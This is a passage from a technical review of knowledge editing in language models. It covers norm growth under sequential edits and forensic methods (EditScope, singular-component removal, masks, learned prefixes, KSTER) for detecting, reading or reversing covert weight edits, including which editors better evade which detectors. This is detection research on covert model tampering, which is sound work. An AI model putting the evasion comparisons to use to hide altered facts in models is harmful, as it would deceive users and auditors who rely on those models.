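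The paper plots most of these norms. It lists numbers for the batch-equivalent MEMIT on Qwen3-8B, where efficacy was still 91.3 after 10,000 edits. This is a strict measure, which counts an edit as successful only if the new object is the most probable answer.

| Edited layer | Norm after 1,000 edits | Norm after 10,000 edits | Least possible change in between | Change if perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
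| 4 | 170 | 212 | 42 | 127 |
| 5 | 177 | 189 | 12 | 66 |
| 6 | 181 | 189 | 8 | 54 |
| 7 | 182 | 192 | 10 | 61 |
| 8 | 191 | 214 | 23 | 97 |

The last two columns follow from the first two norms. The least possible change occurs if the later edits only stretched the matrix. If the edits were perpendicular to the matrix, treating both as long vectors of entries, the squares of their norms would add. In layer 4, a 25% rise in the norm would then correspond to a change three quarters as large as the matrix. A stable norm is therefore weak evidence that ΔW is small.

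The norm can also grow without knowledge editing. Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, found growth in Llama 2 after continued training on 20 billion tokens of Python code, after full fine-tuning and after LoRA fine-tuning. In those cases the attention and feed-forward matrices all grew together. During 2,000 sequential edits to GPT-2 XL with ROME, MEMIT and two other editors, only the edited matrices grew. A few enlarged layers among unchanged ones are therefore a better sign of editing than growth alone.

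Both of these studies state that the norm of an edited matrix always increases. But in the step-by-step curves in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, the norm sometimes drops sharply from one edit to the next, especially on GPT-J. Batches of 100 may have smoothed out such drops in the study of 10,000 edits. ROME edits one fact at a time, so batching cannot explain why the drops don't appear in the 2,000-edit study's ROME results, but widely spaced measurements might.

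### Why the norm grows

The arithmetic of a single edit shows that the norm can fall. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* derives a simple rule for an exact edit when C is the identity matrix. Let v be the old value for the key and v\* the new one. Then

‖W′‖² = ‖W‖² + (|v\*|² − |v|²) / |k|²

The edit replaces the part of W that responds to k and leaves the rest unchanged, so the norm of W rises only if the new value is longer than the old one. If v\* were as long as v but pointed the opposite way, the norm of W would stay the same, but ΔW would have norm 2|v| / |k|. For any other C, the rule holds for W multiplied by the square root of C.

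In practice, new values tend to be longer than old ones, and they get longer as editing proceeds. The same paper measured value lengths at several points during long runs on Llama 3 and GPT-J. The squared lengths of old and new values both rose roughly in line with ‖W‖², but the new values' rose faster. Each edit therefore enlarges the matrix, and the search for the next value then finds a longer vector because the matrix is larger. Under these conditions, the expected ‖W‖² grows exponentially, and the measured growth with MEMIT was close to exponential.

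The order of the edits also matters. When the facts needing the largest MEMIT updates came first, MEMIT's combined score after 300 edits was 51.5, compared with 85.9 in the usual order. The same change lowered AlphaEdit's score after 1,500 edits from 81.8 to 54.7. Facts evidently differ enough in update size to affect whether a long run fails early.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* proves gentler limits on the norm after t edits:

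| Treatment of earlier edits | Upper limit on growth of ‖W‖ |
|---|---|
| Ignored | proportional to t |
| Penalty for disturbing them | proportional to 1 + log t |
| Equivalent to one batch | constant |

The proof of the linear limit assumes that residuals never exceed a fixed length. Longer and longer values break that assumption, so the limit doesn't rule out exponential growth. The paper acknowledges that the assumption fails for models close to collapse.

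The lower two limits also assume that the edited keys cover every direction in key space. In Llama 3 this is impossible before the 14,336th edit, so the proof does not strictly apply to runs of 10,000 edits. Without this assumption, similar reasoning still limits the growth of the batch-equivalent editor to the square root of t.

The batch-equivalent editor also avoids the feedback between matrix and values. It computes every key and target value from the base model, so growth in W cannot lengthen later values. Its advantage over an editor with the ordinary penalty must come from this use of the base model, since the two editors give the same result when their keys and values are the same.

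### Editors that limit the size directly

ENCORE, the editor that Gupta and colleagues propose in their lifelong-editing study, adds a penalty on ‖ΔW‖² to MEMIT's objective. The update becomes

ΔW = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ + βI)⁻¹

with β set to 10 or 20 for CounterFact. This is AlphaEdit's ridge term without the projection. It matters most in directions where C is nearly zero, which are the ones that make ROME's update so large in the third example above. Adding just 0.01 to each diagonal entry of C there reduces the norm at exact fit from 5.00 to 0.98, and the disturbance rises from 0.0705 to 0.098. These figures are almost the same as those of the projected update, although nothing has been projected.

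ENCORE also stops searching for each new value earlier than editors normally do, once the new object is the most probable next token in every context used. Without early stopping, Llama 3 gave edited facts an average probability of 0.99 with EMMET and 0.75 with AlphaEdit, compared with 0.49 for facts it had learned in pretraining. Early stopping reduced the probabilities for edited facts to 0.61 with EMMET and 0.33 with AlphaEdit. A shorter search should also produce a shorter residual, and for a given key the norm of the update is proportional to the residual's length. The study does not measure this effect on single edits.

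After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, the scores were:

| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 |
| MEMIT with early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 |
| MEMIT with norm penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 |
| ENCORE (both) | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.7 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| AlphaEdit with early stopping | 88.4 | 82.1 | 56.5 |
| EMMET | 85.0 | 75.1 | 49.1 |

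The norm penalty accounts for most of ENCORE's improvement over MEMIT. The smaller updates did not reduce editing success, probably because plain MEMIT had already ruined the model. The penalty did not help EMMET. On Llama 2, at the best setting for editing, it lowered EMMET's combined score from 76.3 to 74.1 and did not appreciably improve general ability. AlphaEdit's own ridge term did not stop the norm from doubling.

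One reason may be that a penalty of this kind applies to each update separately. ENCORE and AlphaEdit both penalize distance from the current matrix, not from the base model, so over a long sequence of edits many small steps can still add up to a large ΔW. Norm-Anchor Scaling (NAS), the remedy in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, keeps the update formula and rescales every new value vector to a fixed length. That length comes from 1,000 trial edits on the unedited model and is about 5.3 for Llama 3 and 63 for GPT-J.

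The table shows how many single CounterFact edits each editor made before its combined score fell to 60 or below, first without and then with NAS. The full run had 20,877 edits.

| Editor | Llama 3 (8B) | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 → 1,500 | 1,600 → 3,200 |
| PRUNE | 400 → 1,500 | 1,600 → 3,200 |
| RECT | 400 → 1,400 | 2,800 → 4,800 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 → no collapse | 17,000 → no collapse |

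PRUNE is designed to compress large singular values, but it lasted no longer than plain MEMIT on either model. NAS improved all four editors without weakening single edits. AlphaEdit's single-edit efficacy, for example, was 99.0 with NAS and 98.0 without it. On Llama 3, varying the anchor length between 4.6 and 6.0 changed the combined score after 4,000 edits by less than one point. The size of an editor's values can therefore vary noticeably with little effect on the result, so the norm of ΔW is a poor clue to the settings someone used.

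NAS keeps the norm of W bounded, but ΔW can still be large. A matrix's entries can change a lot without changing its norm, as in the example of a value that reverses direction.

Some editors instead limit how much an edit changes the matrix's main directions. REVIVE, from *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), protects the directions with the largest singular values. Over 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J with MEMIT as the base editor, it substantially limited the growth of the edited matrix in layer 3. SPHERE, from *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025), projects a finished update away from the main directions of W. This projection cannot increase ‖ΔW‖, but it usually makes the update fit the requested edits less closely.

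*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* tested SPHERE, RECT, PRUNE and AdaEdit as additions to a version of AlphaEdit that did not account for earlier edits. Making these additions stricter reduced the change to the weights but also made edits less successful. They postponed collapse by only a few hundred edits. The paper also proves that trimming an update afterwards does not change the limit on long-run growth, as long as the trimming never enlarges the update. RECT always meets this condition, and PRUNE does under most settings.

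## Is the edit less visible when only the edited checkpoint is available?

An examiner who has only the edited checkpoint sees the matrix W′ = W + ΔW, in which the edit is mixed with everything else the layer has learned. In one test that uses only the edited matrix, AlphaEdit's edits appear very well hidden. A method that identifies the new object with at least 96% accuracy after ROME edits to GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 is less than 3% accurate on both models after AlphaEdit edits. In most other tests on the edited checkpoint, however, AlphaEdit's edits are about as easy to undo as MEMIT's.

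### Reading the new object from the edited matrix

EditScope, a method by Youssef and colleagues, trains part of the model to output the new object of an edit from the edited matrix. The input is always the same five new tokens with random embeddings. During training, the researchers swap in one edited matrix after another and adjust one layer of the other weights until the model predicts each edit's new object as the next token. If an edit changes the Space Needle's location to Paris, the model should output "Paris", although the input doesn't mention the Space Needle.

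They trained on 600 edits from 20 relations, where each edit changed one CounterFact fact. They then tested on 300 other edits from the same relations and on 330 edits from 11 new ones. The table also includes MEND, an editor that uses a second network to predict the weight change.

| Editor | Model | Matrices edited | Layer trained | Accuracy, same relations (%) | Accuracy, new relations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
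| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 1 | the edited one | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| ROME | GPT-J | 1 | the edited one | 97.6 | 94.4 |
| ROME | Llama 3 (8B) | 1 | the edited one | 96.5 | 91.2 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 1 | the edited one | 91.2 | 87.5 |
| MEND | GPT-2 XL | 6 | the one before | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| MEND | GPT-J | 6 | the one before | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 5 | the one before | 91.2 | 83.4 |
| MEMIT | Mistral (7B) | 5 | the one before | 66.2 | 61.2 |
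| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 5 | the one before | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 (8B) | 5 | the one before | 2.8 | 0.1 |

ROME's update formula suggests why a fixed input can work. Let f be the key that reaches the edited matrix when the model reads the five tokens. The matrix returns

W′f = Wf + r (kᵀC⁻¹f) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

If f stays the same, only the second term differs between edits. It is a multiple of the residual r, which the editor computes to make the model produce the new object. Training therefore has to find an f that overlaps with C⁻¹k for many different subjects. Only the edited layer and those below it can change f, which fits another result. With ROME, training the edited layer or a single earlier one worked well, but accuracy fell as the trained layer moved further above the edited one.

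Training EditScope requires the original model, because its training matrices come from applying the same editor to that model. The person who later uses EditScope does not need the original. An examiner without it could make practice edits on the suspect checkpoint instead, but every training matrix would then also contain the unknown edit, and Youssef and colleagues did not test this. They also report no results for unedited matrices, for which EditScope would presumably output some object as well. EditScope can therefore help identify what an edit inserted, but it has not been shown to detect whether there was an edit.

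### Why EditScope failed on AlphaEdit

Youssef and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit avoids overfitting to the new object, so the object is less strongly present in the edited weights. But the experiments also differed in how many matrices the editor changed (five for AlphaEdit, one for ROME) and in which layer the researchers trained (the layer before the edited ones for AlphaEdit, the edited layer itself for ROME).

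Neither difference probably explains the failure, because accuracy was 99.5% on GPT-2 XL when MEND changed six matrices and the researchers again trained the preceding layer. The choice of model alone doesn't explain the failure either, because EditScope worked on both of AlphaEdit's models after ROME edits.

The evidence lacks a MEMIT run on GPT-2 XL or Llama 3. MEMIT finds its target values the same way as AlphaEdit and also spreads each edit over several layers, so this run would isolate the effect of the update formula. MEMIT's accuracy differed by 25 points between Qwen2.5 and Mistral, so the model and settings matter a great deal. Still, no other editor came close to AlphaEdit's 2%.

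Gupta and colleagues found that Llama 3 gave edited facts a lower probability with AlphaEdit than with EMMET, which is some evidence that AlphaEdit overfits less. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* reports how far 100 CounterFact edits moved the model's next-token probabilities from those of the base model, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. On GPT-2 XL, the divergence on edited facts was 3.18 for ROME, 2.54 for AlphaEdit and 1.37 for MEMIT. On Llama 3, it was 3.45, 3.28 and 3.85, respectively. So when the prompt names the edited subject, AlphaEdit changes the model's predictions nearly as much as ROME does.

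EditScope never names the subject, though. For its fixed input, AlphaEdit adds

r (kᵀPf) / (1 + kᵀPk)

to the output of an edited matrix, assuming a ridge weight of 1. The residual r still points towards the new object, but it has an effect only if f overlaps with the projected key Pk. The directions that P deletes may contain much of what different subjects' keys have in common. Without a common part, the overlap could be tiny or change sign from one edit to the next, and no single f would work for all of them. This is only a conjecture, but anyone with C could check it by computing kᵀPf for a few hundred subjects.

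The training may also have failed. Youssef and colleagues note that better settings might have improved the Mistral result, and the same could be true of AlphaEdit. No one appears to have published an attempt to repeat the AlphaEdit test. The paper's evidence is strongest for rank-one edits, and its conference version is subtitled *A Study on Rank-One Model Edits*.

The EditScope experiments did not include EMMET, PRUNE or RECT. Judging by their formulas, EditScope should read a single edit from EMMET or PRUNE as well as it reads one from ROME. With one fact in one layer, exact EMMET makes the same update as ROME, and PRUNE leaves an update unchanged unless it is unusually large. The result for RECT is harder to predict because RECT deletes entries of the update.

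### Removing the largest singular components

An examiner can also apply singular value decomposition to W′ itself, which splits the matrix into components of the form σuvᵀ. A large enough edit should show up among the components with the largest σ.

Suppose W has singular values 10 and 1, and an edit adds 20 to the second. The edited matrix has singular values 21 and 10, so removing the top component removes the edit. If the editor instead spreads the change over five layers and adds only 4 to the second singular value of W, the values are 10 and 5, and removing the top component deletes something the model learned in training while leaving the edit in place.

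ROME edits to GPT-2 XL resemble the first case. The top component's output direction had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the update's, where 1 means the same direction. On GPT-J, the similarity was 0.77. On Llama 3, no single component exceeded 0.37 on average, so the edit was spread over several.

Youssef and colleagues remove the top k components from every edited matrix. They measure reversal accuracy, the share of edited facts for which the model then predicts the same next token as the base model. The table gives the best result for each setting and also shows k as a share of the matrix's full rank.

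| Edits | Editor | Model | Best k | Share of rank | Reversal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | ROME | GPT-2 XL | 11 | 0.7% | 94.5% |
| One | ROME | GPT-J | 14 | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| One | ROME | Llama 3 | 15 | 0.4% | 80.0% |
| One | ROME | Qwen2.5 | 10 | 0.3% | 62.9% |
| One | MEMIT | Qwen2.5 | 33 | 0.9% | 54.9% |
| One | MEMIT | Mistral | 54 | 1.3% | 74.8% |
| One | AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 475 | 29.7% | 81% |
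| One | AlphaEdit | Llama 3 | 2,162 | 52.8% | 64% |
| 1,000 in one batch | MEMIT | GPT-J | 105 | 2.6% | 59% |
| 1,000 in one batch | MEMIT | Mistral | 490 | 12.0% | 67% |
| 1,000 in one batch | MEMIT | Qwen2.5 | 1,065 | 29.7% | 47% |
| 1,000 in one batch | AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 550 | 34.4% | 81% |
| 1,000 in one batch | AlphaEdit | Llama 3 | 1,065 | 26.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 in ten batches | MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 750 | 46.9% | 81% |
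| 1,000 in ten batches | MEMIT | GPT-J | 125 | 3.1% | 59% |
| 1,000 in ten batches | MEMIT | Qwen2.5 | 565 | 15.8% | 49% |
| 1,000 in ten batches | AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 465 | 29.1% | 81% |
| 1,000 in ten batches | AlphaEdit | Llama 3 | 1,165 | 28.4% | 62% |

Youssef and colleagues believe that AlphaEdit needs such high values of k because its projection makes the edit less pronounced in the top components. The single-edit results fit this explanation, but the runs with 1,000 facts do not. They tried both MEMIT and AlphaEdit on the same model only in the GPT-2 XL setting with ten batches. In that setting, the best k was higher for MEMIT, which has no projection, and both editors reached 81%.

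The best k is also a poor measure of how deeply an edit is hidden. On Llama 3, it was about half as large for 1,000 AlphaEdit facts as for one, which makes little sense unless the accuracy curve is so flat near its peak that small fluctuations determine the best k. The search ranges also differed between methods. The search for ROME stopped at k = 15, which was also the best value on Llama 3, while the search for AlphaEdit went into the thousands.

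The projection alone could hardly push an edit below 2,000 other components, since P removes only a few dozen directions in Llama 3 at the usual settings. The size of the update may matter more. AlphaEdit spreads each edit over five matrices, so each matrix receives only part of the change. MEMIT does the same, and its single edits also needed more components than ROME's, though far fewer than AlphaEdit's. AlphaEdit's update may also be smaller than MEMIT's for the same edit, which would rank it even lower among W's own components.

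### A second test on the same models

The selective-reversal paper comes closest to a replication. For comparison with its own method, it removes the top 256 components from each edited matrix in GPT-2 XL (16% of the rank) and the top 512 in larger models (12.5% for most of them). The table shows how often the next token agreed with the base model's after 100 CounterFact edits and this removal.

| Model | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
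|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 95% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-J | 81% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 89% | 60% | 60% |
| Mistral (7B) | 84% | 63% | 55% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 79% | 61% | 51% |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit are tied on three of the five models. AlphaEdit's edits are harder to reverse on the other two, by 8 and 10 points, but each figure is based on only 100 facts, so these gaps could partly be chance. On zsRE, AlphaEdit's reversal rate was again lower on Llama 3, at 44% compared with 57% for MEMIT, while both editors' rates were at least 98% on Mistral, GPT-J and Llama 2. The difference on Llama 3 may well be real. The more consistent difference on CounterFact is between ROME, which changes one matrix, and the two editors that change several.

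The GPT-2 XL result also shows that an examiner can reverse most of AlphaEdit's edits by removing 256 components instead of 475. The reversal rate was 83%, slightly higher than the best result in the original experiment, although the prompts and the number of edits differed.

Neither study includes PRUNE or RECT. Even after PRUNE's compression, the strongest parts of a long series of edits should still rank among the top components. RECT could make an edit harder to find because it should weaken the leading component of a one-fact update, which might then no longer stand out from the components of W.

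### Does removing components damage the model?

In the single-edit test on Llama 3, the best AlphaEdit reversal deletes the largest 2,162 of 4,096 components (52.8%) from each of five matrices. These components account for more than 52.8% of each matrix's squared Frobenius norm, so deleting them would probably affect more than the edited fact.

Youssef and colleagues checked general ability only for ROME edits to Llama 3, with 15 components removed from one matrix. On six tasks, including MMLU and sentiment analysis, the reversed models did as well as the edited ones. They report no such test for AlphaEdit. The selective-reversal paper also has results on six tasks, but only for MEMIT edits to Llama 3 reversed with its own method, which weakens selected entries within the top components instead of deleting them.

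There are some indirect clues. Removing hundreds of components from a single matrix seems to do little harm on the prompts tested. After ROME edits to Llama 3, the next token matched the base model's in 80% of cases with 15 components removed and in 79% with 512 removed. Removing components from several matrices can do much more damage. After MEND edits to GPT-J, reversal accuracy was 71.0% with one component removed from each edited matrix and 11.0% with two removed.

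Deleting an edit also doesn't guarantee that the old answer returns. For single MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5, removing 33 components left the new answer in place in 6.1% of cases but restored the original in only 54.9%. In most cases where the original didn't return, the model must have given a third answer. Neither study reports removing the same components from an unedited model as a control to see how many answers change, so it is unclear how many of the failures to restore the original answer come from the removal itself.

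Reversal accuracy is also a lenient measure because it compares only the next token. GPT-2 XL originally continued "David Carney, the" with "former head of the U". After an AlphaEdit edit and the removal of 475 components, it continued with "former governor of the Bank", which still counts as a success. In the five random examples that Youssef and colleagues list for this setting, all five match the original output on the first word, but only two match the whole continuation.

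An examiner would also have trouble choosing k. The best values come from comparing the reversed model with the base model, which the examiner doesn't have. Always removing a fixed number of components, such as 256, doesn't require the base model, but that number may be far too many for one edit and too few for another.

### Other signals in the weights

Youssef and colleagues also looked for signs that a matrix had been edited at all. One sign is the average similarity between the columns of W (rows in their paper, which transposes the matrix). Each column of a ROME update is a multiple of r, and the sign of the corresponding entry of C⁻¹k determines its direction. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, more than 80% of the update's columns point the same way. Adding the update therefore shifts most columns of W in the same direction, which makes them more similar.

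A ROME edit raised the average cosine similarity in the GPT-2 XL matrix from about 0.0001 to between 0.006 and 0.018, depending on the relation. The edited layer also stood out from the model's other layers, so an examiner could spot it without the base model. In Llama 3, about half the columns point in each direction, and similarity did not noticeably increase.

The researchers tested this signal only on ROME. With AlphaEdit, the signs of the entries of Pk would determine the effect, but nobody seems to have measured how evenly they split between positive and negative. AlphaEdit also divides the edit among five matrices, so the tilt in each would probably be smaller.

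A second signal is how easily the model's predictions change when components are removed. Youssef and colleagues took 100 passages from Wikipedia, removed between 0 and 15 top components, and counted how many different five-token continuations the model produced for each passage. GPT-J averaged 1.37 with unedited weights and 2.46 after a ROME edit. Llama 3 averaged 1.36 and 1.84. These averages don't establish a threshold for calling a matrix edited, and ordinary fine-tuning might raise the count too.

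This signal has also been tried only on ROME. It may be weaker for AlphaEdit, because removing at most 15 components might not affect the edit. An examiner could remove up to several hundred, but then predictions from unedited weights would probably vary more too.

A classifier can also infer the relation, such as a person's profession or a company's headquarters, from the edited matrix. A simple one trained on ROME-edited matrices chose the right relation out of 30 in 64.9% of cases on GPT-2 XL, 57.2% on GPT-J and 26.6% on Llama 3, compared with about 3.6% for guessing. The relation and the object from EditScope narrow down the edited fact but don't identify its subject. Sun and colleagues recover the subject from ΔW when the base model is available.

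Examiners can also use classifiers to detect edits, but they need a list of facts to check. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, trains classifiers on the model's hidden states and output probabilities. These reliably separated edited from unedited facts across two models and four editors, even with little training data. However, the paper predates AlphaEdit and does not establish whether a classifier trained on one editor works on another.

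### Recovering the old answer

Two newer methods try to restore the model's pre-edit answer. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask that zeroes a small share of the entries in an edited matrix, to test whether different edits depend on the same entries. If they do, the mask should also reverse edits it wasn't trained on.

For ROME on GPT-2 XL, the mask deleted 10% of the matrix and made the model prefer the original object in 82% of unseen edits. For MEMIT, Holmov and colleagues masked only one of the edited layers, deleting 4.5% of its entries, and the model preferred the original object in 74% of unseen edits. Masking did modest damage. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better, rose from 17.8 for the unedited GPT-2 XL to 17.9 after MEMIT editing and 19.0 after masking.

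They left AlphaEdit to future work. Baser and colleagues have since tested it and also developed MEMENTO, which puts a learned prefix of 16 vectors in front of the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The table shows how often each method restored the base model's top prediction for facts outside the training set.

| Editor | Mask: GPT-2 XL | Mask: GPT-J | Mask: Llama 3 | Prefix: GPT-2 XL | Prefix: GPT-J | Prefix: Llama 3 |
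|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 79% | 72% | 62% | 79% | 80% | 84% |
| AlphaEdit | 78% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 82% | 85% |
| RECT | 79% | 78% | 65% | 80% | 81% | 86% |
| PRUNE | 77% | 73% | 64% | 72% | 74% | 78% |

By this measure, AlphaEdit and RECT hide the old answer no better than MEMIT does. After a PRUNE edit, the old answer is harder to recover with the prefix, by six or seven points. A prefix trained on one editor also worked on the others, with an average success of 77% to 83% for AlphaEdit, depending on the model. An examiner would therefore not need to know which of these editors someone had used.

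The success of a single mask on AlphaEdit is also some evidence against the conjecture that AlphaEdit's edits have little in common. The conjecture could still be true, because the mask may work by weakening the layer's response to subjects in general.

Both methods need known edits and the base model during training, but not afterwards. Baser and colleagues also searched for prefixes of ordinary text, which someone could type into a public interface. These prefixes restored the original prediction for 43% to 52% of AlphaEdit's edits, about the same as for MEMIT.

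An examiner could ask about a suspected fact with and without the prefix and see whether the answer changes. A change would not prove that anyone had edited the fact, because the vector prefixes also helped unedited models recall facts, raising the average share of correct answers from 35.8% to 55.1%. Baser and colleagues did not test how well this comparison separates edited facts from unedited ones.

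## Does comparison with the base model still reveal what was edited?

Someone with both the base model and the edited checkpoint can usually recover the edited subjects, and AlphaEdit hides them no better than MEMIT does. Sun and colleagues rank a list of possible subjects by how well each one fits ΔW, the difference between the edited and base weights. After 100 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 with either editor, the top 100 names included 99% of the edited subjects. By contrast, Youssef and colleagues applied EditScope to the edited matrix alone and recovered the new object in fewer than 3% of AlphaEdit's edits.

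The ranking method, KSTER (KeySpaceReconsTruction-then-EntropyReduction), identifies the edited subjects from ΔW. It then compares the two models' predictions to find which fact about each subject the editor changed, for example the Space Needle's location rather than its architect.

### From the weight difference to the subjects

KSTER relies on a subject's key depending mostly on its name and only slightly on the text before it. Sun and colleagues put ten famous names into ten sentence templates. More than half of Llama 3's attention went to the name's tokens, and the vectors for each name were very similar across templates. An examiner can therefore approximate the editor's key with almost any sentence that contains the name. KSTER uses "The mother tongue of … is", even for subjects that have no mother tongue.

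KSTER examines the lowest edited layer. The layers below it are unchanged, so the base model produces the same keys there that the editor used, apart from differences caused by using a different sentence. The match is looser in higher layers because the editor computed their keys after changing the layers below them.

With MEMIT, the rows of ΔW are combinations of the vectors C⁻¹k, which can point in quite different directions from the keys themselves. Multiplying by C removes this distortion:

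ΔW C = R (I + M)⁻¹ Kᵀ, where M = KᵀC⁻¹K as before

Every row of the product is a combination of the edited keys. In the earlier two-dimensional example, C had 100 and 1 on its diagonal and the edited key was (1, 1), so the rows of ΔW lie along (0.01, 1). The unedited key (0, 1) has a cosine similarity above 0.999 with that direction, while the edited key has only 0.71. After multiplication by C, the rows lie along (1, 1), so the edited key's similarity rises to 1 and the unedited key's falls to 0.71.

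The rank of ΔW gives the number of edited facts, N. A singular value decomposition of ΔW C then yields N right singular vectors. Placed side by side, they form a matrix V_N whose columns span the same space as the edited keys. Each candidate's key k receives the score

ρ = |V_Nᵀ k| / |k|

which is 1 if the key lies entirely within that space and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. KSTER returns the N candidates with the highest scores. For a single ROME edit, the score is just the cosine similarity between the candidate's key and the edited key.

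The high dimension of the keys helps the examiner. In Llama 3, keys have 14,336 entries, so projecting a random vector onto the space spanned by 100 keys would keep only about 8% of its length. Real keys share directions, which raises the scores of unedited subjects, but those scores can rise well above 8% and still be far below 100%.

Sun and colleagues prove that KSTER recovers exactly the right subjects if every edited candidate's key is closer to the space, by some fixed angle, than every unedited candidate's key. That condition nearly assumes the result. The more useful part of the proof shows that ΔW and C determine the space exactly. Whether real keys separate well enough has to be tested by experiment.

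Under the threat model, the examiner also knows the editor's settings, but doesn't need all of them to find MEMIT's subjects. The score doesn't depend on the residuals or the new answers, and the scale of C cancels out.

### What AlphaEdit's projection removes

The rows of an AlphaEdit update are combinations of the projected keys Pk, so the examiner does not need to multiply by C. A candidate's key still contains the part that P removes, however, so KSTER projects it before scoring:

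ρ = |V_Nᵀ Pk| / |Pk|

Here V_N comes from ΔW itself.

The projection destroys information. Sun and colleagues prove that ΔW stays exactly the same if the edited keys change only by a component that P maps to zero, because the keys enter the formula only through PK. Even someone who knew ΔW, P and every residual could not recover (I − P)K, the part of the keys that the projection removes. If two subjects' keys differed only in that part, nobody could tell from ΔW which subject the editor had changed.

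However, the examiner only has to choose among names and can compute the complete key for each one from the base model. Suppose P removes the first of three directions and the edited key is (10, 1, 2), so the rows of ΔW lie along (0, 1, 2). A subject with the key (4, 1, 2) would fit equally well. But for a subject with the key (10, 2, −1), projection reduces the cosine similarity with the edited key from 0.95 to 0. Removing a component that many keys share can therefore make subjects easier to tell apart.

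Confusions like the (4, 1, 2) one should be very rare in practice. At the usual settings, P removes only a few dozen directions in Llama 3, so two subjects would have to match in more than 14,000 remaining directions.

A key that lies mostly in the directions P removes gets a weaker edit, but this doesn't hide the subject, because the score depends on the direction of Pk, not its length. The subject would leave no trace in ΔW only if Pk were zero, and then the edit would have no effect either.

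### Weights compared with outputs

Sun and colleagues tested KSTER on GPT-J and on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They drew 10, 50 or 100 facts at random from the first 2,000 records of CounterFact or zsRE and inserted them in one batch. The candidate list was the subjects of all 2,000 records. Recall is the share of edited subjects that appear among the top N candidates, averaged over five runs. For 100 edits, random guessing would give a recall of about 0.05.

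They also built a test that uses only the models' outputs. It puts each candidate into the mother-tongue sentence, gives the sentence to both models, and selects the N candidates whose next-token probabilities changed most. The measure of change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. These are the recall figures on CounterFact:

| Model | Facts | MEMIT, weights | MEMIT, outputs | AlphaEdit, weights | AlphaEdit, outputs |
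|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 10 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GPT-J | 50 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| GPT-J | 100 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 | 50 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 | 100 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.51 |

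Recall from the weights never differed by more than 0.01 between the two editors, and on zsRE it never fell below 0.98. The misses were also narrow. In separate runs on Llama 3 with 100 CounterFact edits, the edited subjects had an average rank of 50.8 with both editors, compared with 50.5 for a perfect ranking.

When only the outputs are compared, recall falls as the batch grows. Each edit slightly changes the predictions for other names, and with 100 edits these side effects can exceed the change for an edited subject.

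On Llama 3, AlphaEdit's edits are clearly harder to find from the outputs than MEMIT's. This could mean that AlphaEdit changes other facts about the edited subject less, or that it disturbs unedited subjects more. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The size of the gap also depends on the sentence used. With "The mother tongue of … is", recall was 0.68 for MEMIT and 0.45 for AlphaEdit, but with "…, who is" it was 0.59 and 0.53.

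The advantage is smaller or absent in the other two models. On Qwen2.5 with 100 CounterFact edits, AlphaEdit's recall from the outputs was within 0.01 of MEMIT's for three of the five sentences tested, and 0.05 and 0.08 lower for the other two. On GPT-J with 100 zsRE edits, AlphaEdit's recall was 0.96, slightly higher than MEMIT's 0.92.

The output figures come from a simple test that puts each name into one sentence, usually unrelated to the edited fact. An examiner who tried dozens of sentences per name would probably find more edits. KSTER is much less sensitive to the choice of sentence, and its recall was at least 0.93 with each of the five sentences.

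For single edits, the outputs are nearly as revealing as the weights. Across the three models and two datasets, KSTER found the subject in all 30 ROME edits, and the output test found it in 29.

A list of 2,000 candidates is short, so Sun and colleagues also added names from the film database IMDb until the list had 10 million entries. For 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 3, recall on CounterFact fell only from 0.99 to 0.96. However, the added names may be easy to rule out because they belong to people, while many CounterFact subjects are places, companies or works. There are no corresponding results for AlphaEdit, but nothing in its formula suggests that they would be much worse.

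### From the subject to the changed fact

Once KSTER has found a subject, it looks for the prompt that the editor used. It tries 1,000 candidate prompts, such as "The headquarters of … is in", and computes the entropy H of each model's next-token probabilities. Entropy is high when many tokens are plausible and close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability. Editors usually make the model very confident of the new answer, so the entropy should drop sharply for the edited prompt. The score is

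(H_before − H_after) / (H_after + 10⁻⁹)

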